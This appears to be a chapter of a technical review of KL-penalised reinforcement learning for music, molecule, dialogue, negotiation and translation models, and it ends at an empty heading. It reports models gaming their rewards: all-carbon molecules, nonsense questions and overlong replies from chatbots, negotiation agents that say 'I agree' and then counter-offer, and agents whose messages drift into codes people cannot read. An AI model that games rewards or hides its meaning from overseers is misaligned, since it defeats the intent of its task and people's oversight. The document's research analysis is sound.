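Most of the targeted scores improved, but validity rose only modestly and QED fell sharply. The new molecules were simpler and contained more carbon. Jaques and colleagues explained that simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and that the prior already gave carbon a high probability. In general, the penalty discourages output with low probability under the pretrained model, so it gives little protection against an exploit built from common characters. A very short string also incurs little penalty, because its probability under ρ is a product of only a few factors.

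It is unclear which algorithm produced these results. According to the text, the team used Ψ-learning, but the column in the results table is labelled Q, the label for the log-prior version in the melody table. A log-prior reward without an entropy term favours a single output, which will often be short. Simple molecules are therefore expected if the team used Q, but if it used Ψ-learning, they appeared despite the full KL penalty. The experiment had no reward-only model and no second algorithm for comparison, so it cannot show whether the choice of algorithm explains the simple molecules.

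### REINVENT

In April 2017, Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca ran the missing comparison in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a system called REINVENT. They credited the work by Jaques and colleagues with the idea of using the prior's likelihood, and said REINVENT was meant to avoid that work's hand-written rules and overly simple molecules.

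Their prior was a larger recurrent network, trained on 1.5 million molecules from the ChEMBL database, and 94% of its strings were valid. A scoring function S gives each finished string a number from −1 to 1. Training then minimises the squared error

L(x) = [log ρ(x) + σ S(x) − log π(x)]²

where σ sets the weight of the score. They called the sum of the first two terms the augmented likelihood. The error is zero when π(x) = ρ(x) exp(σ S(x)), which is the optimum under a KL penalty with σ = 1/β, except that it lacks the division by Z. In the earlier three-output example with β = 1, these target values add up to 2.97. Probabilities must add up to one, so no policy can bring the loss to zero for every string.

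On average, the missing constant makes no difference to training. The program samples strings from the current policy and, treating those strings as fixed, changes the weights to reduce the error. The average change is proportional to

E[(log ρ(x) + σ S(x) − log π(x)) ∇ log π(x)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The average of ∇ log π(x) over the policy's own samples is zero, because the total probability always stays at one. Subtracting log Z inside the bracket therefore leaves the average change the same, and turns the bracket into log π∗(x) − log π(x). The result is the gradient that reduces KL(π, π∗). REINVENT's loss thus leads toward the same optimum as KL control, although Olivecrona and colleagues derived it without using control theory and cited none of the control literature.

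Their first test was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid string scored 1 without sulphur and −1 with it, and an invalid string scored 0. They trained each model for 1,000 steps with three random seeds, then sampled 12,800 strings. The chemical properties in the table are averages for the sulphur-free molecules.

| | Prior | Reward only | Log-prior reward | REINVENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
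| Valid strings | 94% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| LogP | 3.36 | 11.3 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.39 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.41 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.11 | 2.26 |

The reward-only model exploited the score by writing mostly carbon, much as the model in *Sequence Tutor* had. The log-prior reward prevented this, because long rows of carbon were improbable under the prior, but it led to small, simple molecules. REINVENT avoided sulphur as well as the reward-only model did, while keeping the other properties almost the same as in the prior.

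These figures also agree well with the formula for the optimum. With σ = 2, the formula multiplies the probability of each valid sulphur-free molecule by 7.39 and that of each molecule with sulphur by 0.14. For a prior with 34% sulphur-containing molecules, it predicts about 99% without sulphur, compared with 98% in the experiment. All the valid sulphur-free molecules have the same score, so their probabilities relative to one another should not change, which explains why weight, logP and the other averages barely moved.

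This is much stronger evidence than the music study for the difference between a log-prior reward and a full KL penalty, though it comes from one simple task. It does not directly test *Sequence Tutor*, whose Ψ and G versions already included the entropy term. Olivecrona and colleagues also started from a far better prior, which may be one reason they needed no hand-written penalties. They tried adding an entropy bonus to the log-prior reward and found that it made the model worse at writing valid strings. In theory, a bonus of the right size turns the log-prior reward into the full KL penalty, but they did not report the size they used.

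In a more practical test, they scored molecules with a classifier that predicts activity against a dopamine receptor, and removed all known active molecules from the prior's training data. Training with σ = 7 still raised the share of output classified as active from 2% to 96%. The fine-tuned model also generated 7% of a held-out set of molecules that laboratory tests had confirmed as active, compared with 0.3% for the prior. The prior still affected the outcome, since removing the known actives from its data made it about three times less likely to generate a held-out molecule and reduced the fine-tuned model's likelihood by a similar factor.

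The method is still in use. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) builds on REINVENT4, a later version that still trains toward the prior's log-likelihood plus a score. The paper describes the prior as a regulariser that keeps the molecules chemically plausible.

### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Jaques and colleagues claimed that the KL penalty also keeps the output diverse, because it contains an entropy term. They did not measure diversity directly, and neither of their results tables includes the number of distinct melodies or molecules.

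GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the many kinds of good output available. People often blame it on the training algorithm, but GX-Chen and colleagues argued that the objective itself usually calls for it. Their argument uses the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs at the optimum:

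π∗(x) / π∗(y) = [ρ(x) / ρ(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β)

Small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is low. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low coefficient. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 over another output multiplies an output's relative probability by about 22,000. Entropy regularisation without a prior has the same problem because it keeps the exponential.

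If the rewards are equal, the exponential equals one and the ratio is the same as under ρ, whatever the value of β. Correct answers in mathematics and programming often all earn the same reward, so one that the pretrained model writes a hundred times less often than another is still a hundred times rarer at the optimum. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between correct ones.

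Their title is broader than their result. According to the original abstract, coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the prior's probabilities, and common settings "tend to" produce a narrow optimum. Jaques and colleagues were right that the optimal policy is stochastic under a full KL penalty but not under a log-prior reward. The penalty also preserves the prior's relative probabilities among equally rewarded outputs, which is what the sulphur experiment needed. But it cannot make those outputs more evenly distributed than they were under the prior, and it preserves little variety among outputs whose rewards differ by many multiples of β.

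REINVENT produced both outcomes. In the sulphur task, the best and worst scores differed by 2, so with σ = 2 the largest factor between two molecules was exp(4), or about 55, and the output stayed varied. In another experiment, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to the drug celecoxib with σ = 15. The same gap in scores now gave a factor of exp(30), or about ten trillion, and after 200 training steps the model was generating mostly celecoxib.

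They repeated this experiment after removing celecoxib and 1,803 similar molecules from the prior's training data. The model still found the drug, but more slowly. By the end, about a third of its outputs were celecoxib and another third were a close relative lacking one methyl group. The formula predicts these roughly equal shares. Celecoxib had a log-probability of −19.2 under the new prior and a weighted score of 15, for a total of −4.2. The relative had a higher log-probability, −15.2, but its similarity of 0.87 gave it a weighted score of only 11.1, for a total of −4.1. The loss of variety therefore came from the objective at that setting, and a better optimiser would not have prevented it.

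*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof, based on the same optimum, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. If ρ gives every output some probability, then so does π∗, because the exponential is never zero, and the policy cannot become deterministic. The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. In the three-output example with β = 0.1, the third output gets almost all the probability and the other two share about 10⁻¹⁶. By the proof's definition this policy has not collapsed, even though the other two outputs would never appear in practice.

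The optimum can also be reached only if the network can represent it exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where it cannot and every output is either valid or invalid. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches ρ restricted to valid outputs, which may still be very diverse. But a real network may be able to represent only a broad policy with some errors or a narrow one with none. A weak penalty can then favour collapse to the narrow policy, even though the theoretical optimum is diverse. Suppose the broad policy is valid 95% of the time at a divergence of 1 nat, and the narrow one is always valid at a divergence of 5 nats. The narrow policy has the higher penalised reward whenever β is below 0.0125.

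Researchers have proposed changing the reward instead of relying on the penalty. In the conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good outputs that are rare under ρ until all good outputs have equal probability at the optimum. They report greater diversity and better performance with both language models and chemical models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty can counteract only if it is carefully tuned. Its remedy is to divide each output's reward by its probability under the current policy, so that a good output receives a larger reward when it is rare.

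Raising the KL coefficient can reduce accuracy. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) compares its method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, using a relatively high coefficient of 0.04. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but kept the policy too close to the base model, which made accuracy much lower.

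## Learning from recorded conversations: offline KL control in dialogue, 2019

The rewards in the music and molecule experiments came from programs that could score as many new outputs as training needed. In conversation, the reward depends on how a person reacts, so each new trial is slow and expensive. Users may also teach a chatbot things its developers don't want, and one that Microsoft released in 2016 was praising Hitler within a day. Offline reinforcement learning avoids both problems because developers train on recorded conversations and test the result before releasing it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, calls this a natural approach to dialogue, because a policy learning from live conversations would talk mostly nonsense at first.

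In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied KL control to this problem. The penalty was the same as in *Sequence Tutor*, but its new purpose was to keep the model away from replies whose value it could not reliably estimate.

### Why a fixed batch leads to overestimation

Q-learning's training target includes the highest estimated value among all possible next tokens, which here meant a vocabulary of 20,000. A recording shows only one choice at each point, so the network has to guess the value of nearly every token.

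Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They trained two agents simultaneously, with the same algorithm and data, to control a simulated hopping robot. Only one agent chose the actions that went into the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. In another test the data came from an expert, but the agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent corrects such overestimates by trying the action and observing the result, but it can't do this when it learns only from a fixed batch of data.

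Taking a maximum makes the problem worse because it introduces the bias that G-learning was designed to correct, which Fox and colleagues compared to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The bias grows with the number of options. Suppose that every token has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 8 estimates, a plausible number of actions for a video game, is 1.4 on average, while the highest of 20,000 is about 4.0. The update then passes this error back to the estimates for earlier tokens.

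### What a pretrained prior adds

With a KL penalty, the soft maximum from G-learning replaces the hard one:

log Σ ρ(a′ | s′) exp G(s′, a′)

In the same example, this overestimates the value by at most 0.5 on average, however large the vocabulary. The errors now enter through the logarithm of a weighted average of exp(error). That weighted average has an expected value of exp(0.5) for any number of tokens, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

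The errors for unfamiliar tokens may be much larger than this example assumes, but such tokens usually have a low probability under ρ. A token with a probability of one in a million has a negative log probability of 13.8 nats. If the KL coefficient c is 2, its estimated value must be 27.6 points higher than that of a nearly certain token before the policy gives the two equal weight. *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) contains a general theorem that penalising the KL divergence from a reference policy is equivalent to reducing each action's value by the negative log of its probability under that policy.

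*Sequence Tutor* gave a different argument for the penalty. Its reward was incomplete, so a model that estimated that reward perfectly could still have written long rows of carbon atoms. In offline learning, the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward, because the model's estimates of the reward are unreliable outside the batch.

The two arguments also imply different priors. A prior meant to preserve musical quality should be learned from good music, while one meant to limit extrapolation error should give high probability to whatever the batch contains, good or bad. Jaques and colleagues used a language model trained on other conversations, arguing that it estimated word probabilities better than any model trained on a small batch could. This prior discourages gibberish but gives less protection against fluent replies that are missing from the batch.

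G-learning phased out its penalty as the agent collected data. In offline learning the batch of data is fixed, so there is no similar reason to phase the penalty out.

### The Way Off-Policy method

The objective is again E[r]/c − KL(π, ρ). *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, used c = 2 and a discount factor of 0.5. The main version, KL-control Ψ, uses the Ψ-learning target from *Sequence Tutor*, and a second version, KL-control Q, adds the KL penalty to ordinary Q-learning.

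The Ψ-learning target includes log ρ only for the token in the recording, and the network never receives a target for the other tokens at that step, so their protection must be indirect. As in the music experiment, the network's first outputs equal log ρ up to a constant, and the targets push these outputs to stay on that scale. Batch Q, the team's name for plain Q-learning on the recordings, began with the same weights, but its targets were made only of rewards. Plots in the 2020 paper show that models without the penalty moved away from the prior quickly and continuously, while those with it stayed closer throughout training.

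The method also uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. The program runs the target network several times with different selections (five in the 2020 paper) and keeps the lowest estimate. This is a cautious choice when the estimates differ, and it changes little when the batch contains many similar examples, because the estimates should then be close. But an error that occurs under every selection will also be in the lowest estimate.

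Jaques and colleagues also described an averaged prior, which combines the probabilities of the chatbots that produced the batch. This prior suits the argument about extrapolation error better than a single language model does, because those chatbots wrote the replies that have rewards. In the 2020 paper, the team credited Scott Fujimoto with suggesting the idea.

The main competing method was Fujimoto's Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a model to imitate the actions in the batch, samples several actions from that model, and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. Jaques and colleagues adapted BCQ to words by sampling tokens from the pretrained language model, and added the same dropout estimates. They called this version DBCQ.

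DBCQ considers only tokens sampled from the prior, but its text can still be much less natural than the prior's. Suppose the prior gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, and DBCQ samples ten tokens. B appears among them 65% of the time. If the value estimates are pure noise, B gets the highest value in half of those cases, so DBCQ chooses it 33% of the time instead of 10%. This happens at every step of a sentence. Jaques and colleagues offered a related explanation for DBCQ's poor results: its Q-network drifted from the prior, lost the ability to recognize realistic language, and chose badly among the samples.

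### Rewards from the user's own words

Asking people to rate every reply interrupts the conversation, and most users don't bother. Jaques and colleagues therefore looked for signs of satisfaction in the conversation itself. They computed these rewards directly from the recorded text, without training a reward model on people's comparisons. The main ones, with the formulas from the 2020 appendix, were:

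- **User sentiment.** A network trained on tweets predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message, and a weighted sum of the predictions gave a score for how positive it was.
- **Laughter.** A program counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's message.
- **Conversation length.** In a conversation of N replies, reply n earned N multiplied by γ^(N−n).
- **Similarity.** The chatbot earned more when its reply was close in meaning to what the user had just written.
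- **Questions.** A reply earned 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

These rewards differ greatly in how much the chatbot controls them. It can ask a question in any reply, but it can't guarantee that the user will laugh, and it has even less control over the length of the conversation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the ninth reply in a ten-reply conversation earns 5 points and the first earns 0.02, so the first reply gets almost no credit for keeping the user interested. Jaques later recalled on the podcast Talk RL that rewards spread over a whole conversation had been very difficult to optimise.

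### The 2019 study

The team trained over 40 chatbots with different designs and data sets, using film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, and put them online for people to talk to. This produced 14,232 pairs of user input and chatbot response. The team trained new models on these pairs with each offline algorithm, then recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk to chat with the new models. The raters gave 718 sets of ratings, each with scores from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total could range from 5 to 35.

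The table also includes the 2020 study, which used a larger batch and a simpler base model. The 2020 paper's appendix gives the score of the prior for the 2019 models.

| Mean total rating | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained prior, with no reward training | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q with dropout estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
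| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |

In 2019 the KL-control models scored significantly higher than the other offline methods (F = 4.781, p < 0.05). Dropout alone made little difference, so the improvement probably came from the prior. The Ψ version scored slightly higher than the Q version in 2019 and slightly lower in 2020, but both differences were well within the margin of error. As in the music study, the ratings gave no clear reason to prefer Ψ-learning.

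Batch Q exploited the reward by putting a question in every turn and making every reply as long as the program allowed. Many of the questions made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?". The reward for questions explains the questions but not the length, since one question word and one question mark are enough for the full point. The length may come from how the team distributed rewards. Jaques said on Talk RL that they spread sentence-level rewards equally over the tokens in a sentence. A network trained with a little reward on every token may predict more reward for a longer reply.

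The KL-control models wrote plausible sentences and still drew positive reactions. But according to a footnote in the 2019 paper, none of the trained models had beaten the prior on quality ratings. The prior scored almost four points higher than KL-control Ψ, a large gap, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The two were nearly equal only on empathy, at 3.45 and 3.47.

The prior was the best chatbot in the study, so a method that stayed closer to it than Batch Q did would probably have scored higher than Batch Q even if it had learned nothing useful from the recordings. The ratings are good evidence that the penalty reduced the damage from offline training, but they provide no evidence that the training improved the chatbot overall.

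### The argument over the baseline

Three months later, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) disputed the comparison with BCQ in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They called DBCQ a "naïve" variant, although the 2020 paper thanks Fujimoto for approving it. Their own adaptation needs no sampling, because with a finite list of actions the program can compute the probability of each one. It then rules out any action whose probability falls below a fraction of the highest. They set the fraction at 0.3, so if the most likely action has a probability of 0.2, the program considers only those above 0.06.

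Fujimoto and colleagues tested the algorithms on nine Atari games, using ten million recorded steps from a partly trained player. The new version of BCQ beat every other method in every game. KL control often began well and then failed, except in Enduro and Seaquest. The failures coincided with increasingly negative value estimates. They concluded that KL control was not robust to its settings or to a change of task, though they said more tuning might have stabilised it. In most games, BCQ only matched the recorded player without its random moves, and they described it as closer to robust imitation.

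The test shows that KL control can fail badly in offline learning, but it is weaker evidence about dialogue. The prior came from the batch itself, so it added no outside knowledge, as a pretrained language model would. Fujimoto and colleagues kept c = 2 from the dialogue work but used a discount factor of 0.99. The higher discount factor may help explain the falling estimates, because taking the lowest of several dropout estimates lowers every target. If this lowers each estimate of future value by d, the accumulated error approaches d with a discount factor of 0.5 and 99d with a discount factor of 0.99.

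The 2020 paper reports the opposite result on a much simpler task. In CartPole, where a program balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, Way Off-Policy beat Batch Q, DBCQ and direct imitation on all four kinds of data tested. When the recordings came only from an expert, Batch Q failed to learn. The penalty in these tests gave log ρ a weight of 0.5 and −log π a weight of 0.1, so it was not a true KL divergence. For a single decision, the optimum under those weights is proportional to ρ⁵ exp(10r), and the fifth power concentrates the policy much more heavily than the prior on the prior's most likely actions. The 2020 paper does not include Fujimoto's improved version of BCQ, so neither study settles which method is better for conversation.

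Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put both methods into a common framework and tested many variants on four simulated robots. They found that simple ways of keeping a policy close to its data often worked well. A fixed penalty coefficient, as in the dialogue work, did slightly better than one adjusted during training. Results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, so they searched over several values for each method and robot. These findings support the general idea behind the dialogue paper, although Wu, Tucker and Nachum's reference was an estimate of the policy that had collected the data rather than a separately trained model.

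Later methods for language used the reference model differently. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) uses learned values to adjust the probabilities of a model of the data directly, instead of training a separate policy. It also adds a term to the Q-function's loss that makes its estimates more conservative. Adjusting the data model's probabilities protects more directly against unrecorded tokens than the Ψ update does, because the data model still supplies a probability for every token when the system generates text.

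*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalizes KL(ρ, π) instead of KL(π, ρ). The training text comes from ρ, so the recordings are enough to estimate this divergence, whereas estimating KL(π, ρ) by sampling requires new text from the policy. The Ψ update needs no new text because it sums over the whole vocabulary at each step.

### The 2020 follow-up

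For the version published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2020, the team collected 46,061 pairs of input and response, of which 45,179 remained after they removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs. They also chose the rewards more systematically. Users could vote each reply up or down, so the team computed 30 candidate rewards and checked which were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length failed this test. The team combined eight rewards in the end, including new ones for positive language from the chatbot and for avoiding repetition.

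Another 80 people gave 600 ratings after chatting with each model for at least six turns. The KL-control models again scored higher than the other offline methods (F = 7.328, p < 0.005) but well below the prior. With more than three times as much data, the better KL-control model still scored almost four points below the prior.

The new study gave better evidence that the models had learned from people. The team measured how much positive feeling and laughter each chatbot drew from its users, in standard deviations from the mean. KL-control Ψ scored 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the prior and −0.20 for DBCQ. People therefore responded more warmly to a chatbot that they rated much lower. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good, and left open what to optimise.

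They also trained models on one reward at a time, using KL-control Ψ in both studies.

| Reward used in training | Total rating, 2019 models | Total rating, 2020 models |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Questions asked | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Little repetition | | 15.48 |
| All rewards combined | 14.67 | 11.30 |

In the 2019 models, training on user sentiment worked better than training on manual votes. Jaques and colleagues explained that votes were too rare to learn from, while every message carries some sentiment. Jaques repeated this point on Talk RL, saying that imperfect signals had still done better than thumbs up and thumbs down. The explanation about rare votes is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 2019 difference was only about twice its standard error and came from a comparison of eight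 rewards, so it could easily have been chance. In the 2020 totals, votes scored slightly higher than sentiment, at 14.53 against 14.40. Sentiment came first on the single question about quality, with 2.60 against 2.53, but the margin of error was about 0.5.

The prior and the KL-control models differed most in diversity, where the prior scored 4.05 and KL-control Ψ scored 2.30. All the models trained on the combined rewards repeated themselves more than the prior did, even though two of the eight rewards discouraged repetition. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the small batch had led the models to settle on a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. In 2020, the model trained to avoid repetition did best and came within the margin of error of the prior, which is consistent with these results.

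Jaques described the same behaviour on Talk RL, saying that the agent had become repetitive and "overly positive, polite and cheerful". Jaques suspected that the model had quickly overfitted to the limited data, and noted that the entropy term had not prevented the loss of variety. The team had noticed the change in tone at the time and measured it by counting phrases such as "have a great day" and "you're not alone". Such phrases are common in conversation, so the prior gives them a fairly high probability and a chatbot can repeat them without adding much KL divergence.

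## Agents that stopped using English: negotiation and translation games

The chatbots in the dialogue studies became repetitive, but they still wrote readable English. Nothing keeps messages readable when two neural networks exchange them only with each other. If both networks start with a human language and developers train them with rewards only for completing a task, their messages can lose their grammar or change their meaning while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this language drift. A neighbouring field, emergent communication, studies the codes that develop between agents that start untrained.

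### Negotiation agents at Facebook

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English over a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is always worth 10 points to each player. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In one game, with one book, one hat and three balls, the book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For its human opponent, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The agent got the book and the hat for 10 points, and the human got the balls for 6.

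The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Mechanical Turk and trained a recurrent network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too easily, so the team fine-tuned it with REINFORCE, using the points from each finished negotiation as the reward. When they updated both agents in a conversation, the agents' language diverged from human language.

"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" kept its agent from drifting away from human language without using a KL term. It trained only one agent, against a frozen copy of the original imitation model, and followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one supervised update on the human dialogues.

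Freezing the partner helps because a private code needs a listener that has learned it, and a frozen partner can't learn one. But the partner is still a neural network, and odd text might happen to draw concessions from it. The supervised updates discourage such text, much as the likelihood term did in the summarization work by Paulus and colleagues. The frozen partner is part of the environment rather than a prior, and the objective has no term that measures how far the agent has moved from its pretrained version.

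With both measures in place, the language changed little. The model's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues noted that even this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The fine-tuned agent outscored its frozen partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged only 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitation model. Its average against people was lower because only 67.3% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model. The reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

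Another version of the agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. Its English was fluent, but it often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so "I agree" no longer signalled agreement. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came at the end of the bargaining, and Lewis and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to expect no further resistance after them.

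### The "secret language" story

Facebook described both the divergence and the remedy when it announced the research on 14 June 2017. A month later, Fast Co. Design printed part of a conversation between two drifted agents, in which one wrote "I can can I I everything else" and the other repeated "to me" many times. By the end of July, news outlets around the world were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017) traced how these reports grew out of the Fast Co. Design article.

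Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had wanted bots that could talk to people, so it changed the training and stopped the experiments in which the agents misused English. Dhruv Batra, another member of the team, said the cause was "no reward to sticking to English language" and called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Batra saw the same reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and thought the reaction revealed more about people than about bots.

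The agents may have been using a kind of code. Batra gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, and Lewis said that "in some sense" they had a simple language. But *Deal or No Deal?* does not measure the drifted messages, so it does not show how much information the repetition carried.

### Measuring drift with human judges

Later that year, Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, measured what they called "language drifting". They used GuessWhat?!, a game about finding an object in a picture. One network asks questions, a second answers them, and a third guesses the object. Training all three on success raised the success rate from 41.7% to 82.9%, close to the human rate of 84.4%.

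The conversations got worse at the same time. Human judges agreed with only 59% of the answers. They also ranked questions from five versions of the system and put this version last almost every time, with an average rank of 4.98. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the guesser, which continued to train on the generated conversations, had adapted to the unnatural language and kept rewarding it. They then removed repetitive questions before passing the conversations to the guesser. Agreement rose to 68% and the average rank improved to 3.53, while success fell slightly, to 81.3%. They still named language drift as the main problem with their method.

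Human judges can recognize a strange question, but a conversation has no single correct question to compare it with. Lewis and colleagues had also pointed out that a change in wording may be a change in strategy.

### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game with a correct answer for every message. A French-English agent reads a French caption and writes a message in English. An English-German agent sees only that message and translates it into German. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. The second agent trains at the same time, by maximum likelihood, to produce that caption from the message.

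Both agents began as translation models trained on TED talks. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned them on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 pictures with matching captions in French, English and German. The game does not use the English captions, so they can serve as references for evaluation. BLEU between the message and the English caption measures drift, and BLEU between the final output and the German caption measures success. Since the French caption determines what the message should mean, a message with a different meaning would give the agent no strategic advantage.

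The French-English agent also wrote very long messages, because it had no incentive to stop and kept repeating tokens. Extra words lower BLEU even when the rest of a message is good. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each message to the length of the French caption, so that a fall in BLEU would reflect a change in the language itself.

"Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding" tested two additions to the reward. The first, a log-prior reward, was the log-probability of the message under a separate language model. The second, called grounding, came from a pretrained network that matches captions to pictures, and it was higher when the message fitted the picture paired with the French caption. Scores for the systems fine-tuned with reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

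| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Fine-tuning the English-German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward + grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward + language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward + language model (MS COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward + language model (Flickr30k captions) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
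| Task reward + language model (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Task reward + language model (Wikipedia) + grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task reward + language model (MS COCO) + grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Task reward + language model (Flickr30k) + grounding | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| Task reward + language model (all three) + grounding | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With the task reward alone, German BLEU rose by 8.2 points and English BLEU fell by 14.8. Most of the German improvement did not require drift, since German BLEU still rose by 6.1 points when Lee and colleagues froze the French-English agent and trained only its partner. Training the French-English agent as well added about 2 points of German BLEU and cut the English score by more than half.

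Adding a language model recovered much of the English, especially when its training data resembled the captions. It also improved the German, so the agents did not have to drift from English to do well at the task. Lee and colleagues suggested that the constraints kept the messages within a smaller and more stable range. The English-German agent keeps learning from its partner's latest messages, and a stable language should be easier to learn.

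Grounding alone made little difference to the English. Combined with a language model, it added 1.1 to 2.0 points of English BLEU. Lee and colleagues reported statistically significant differences for all four language models, but they tested sentences from one run of each method. Their test therefore left out variation between runs, which had a standard deviation as high as 1.9 points. The improvement appeared with every language model, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

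### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

A language model can score how much a message looks like English, but not whether it is a correct translation. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with an invented example in which an agent needs to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence "democracy is a political system" would score well under a language model, and the agent's partner could learn to translate it as two elephants and a lion.

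The actual messages drifted less extremely. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the agent with only the task reward wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and kept repeating the last word. Its partner still produced the German for "an older man", so "teaching" had apparently come to mean "man". The agent with the language model wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. This is much better English, but the message and its German translation both omit the jacket's colour, which the agent with grounding kept.

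In one model, "punk" had come to mean "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 messages whose English caption contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two. The partner correctly translated one such message into German as a child sitting on a rock. Lee and colleagues found other such changes in models trained with the task reward alone, fewer in models that also had a language-model reward, and none in models that had both a language model and grounding.

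They also used the TED talk data to measure how often the agents reproduced different kinds of words from the English reference translations.

| Words reproduced | Task reward | + language model | + language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

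The language model brought back many function words, which hold a sentence together, but it hardly changed the results for nouns and verbs and worsened those for adjectives. This is strong evidence that it improved the form of the messages more than their content. Messages from agents without grounding had lower English BLEU than those from agents with it, but were slightly more probable on average under a language model, so this probability did not reveal the problem.

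Word frequencies changed too. With the task reward alone, the agents used common words too rarely, perhaps because words like "the" do little to distinguish one caption from another. The language-model reward made them use common tokens too often. The clearest case was the quotation mark, which is frequent in many language-modelling data sets but rare in image captions. Agents with this reward used 2,438 different tokens on the Multi30k development set, down from 2,867 before fine-tuning. Adding grounding brought the frequencies closest to those of the pretrained agent.

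### A KL penalty with two coefficients

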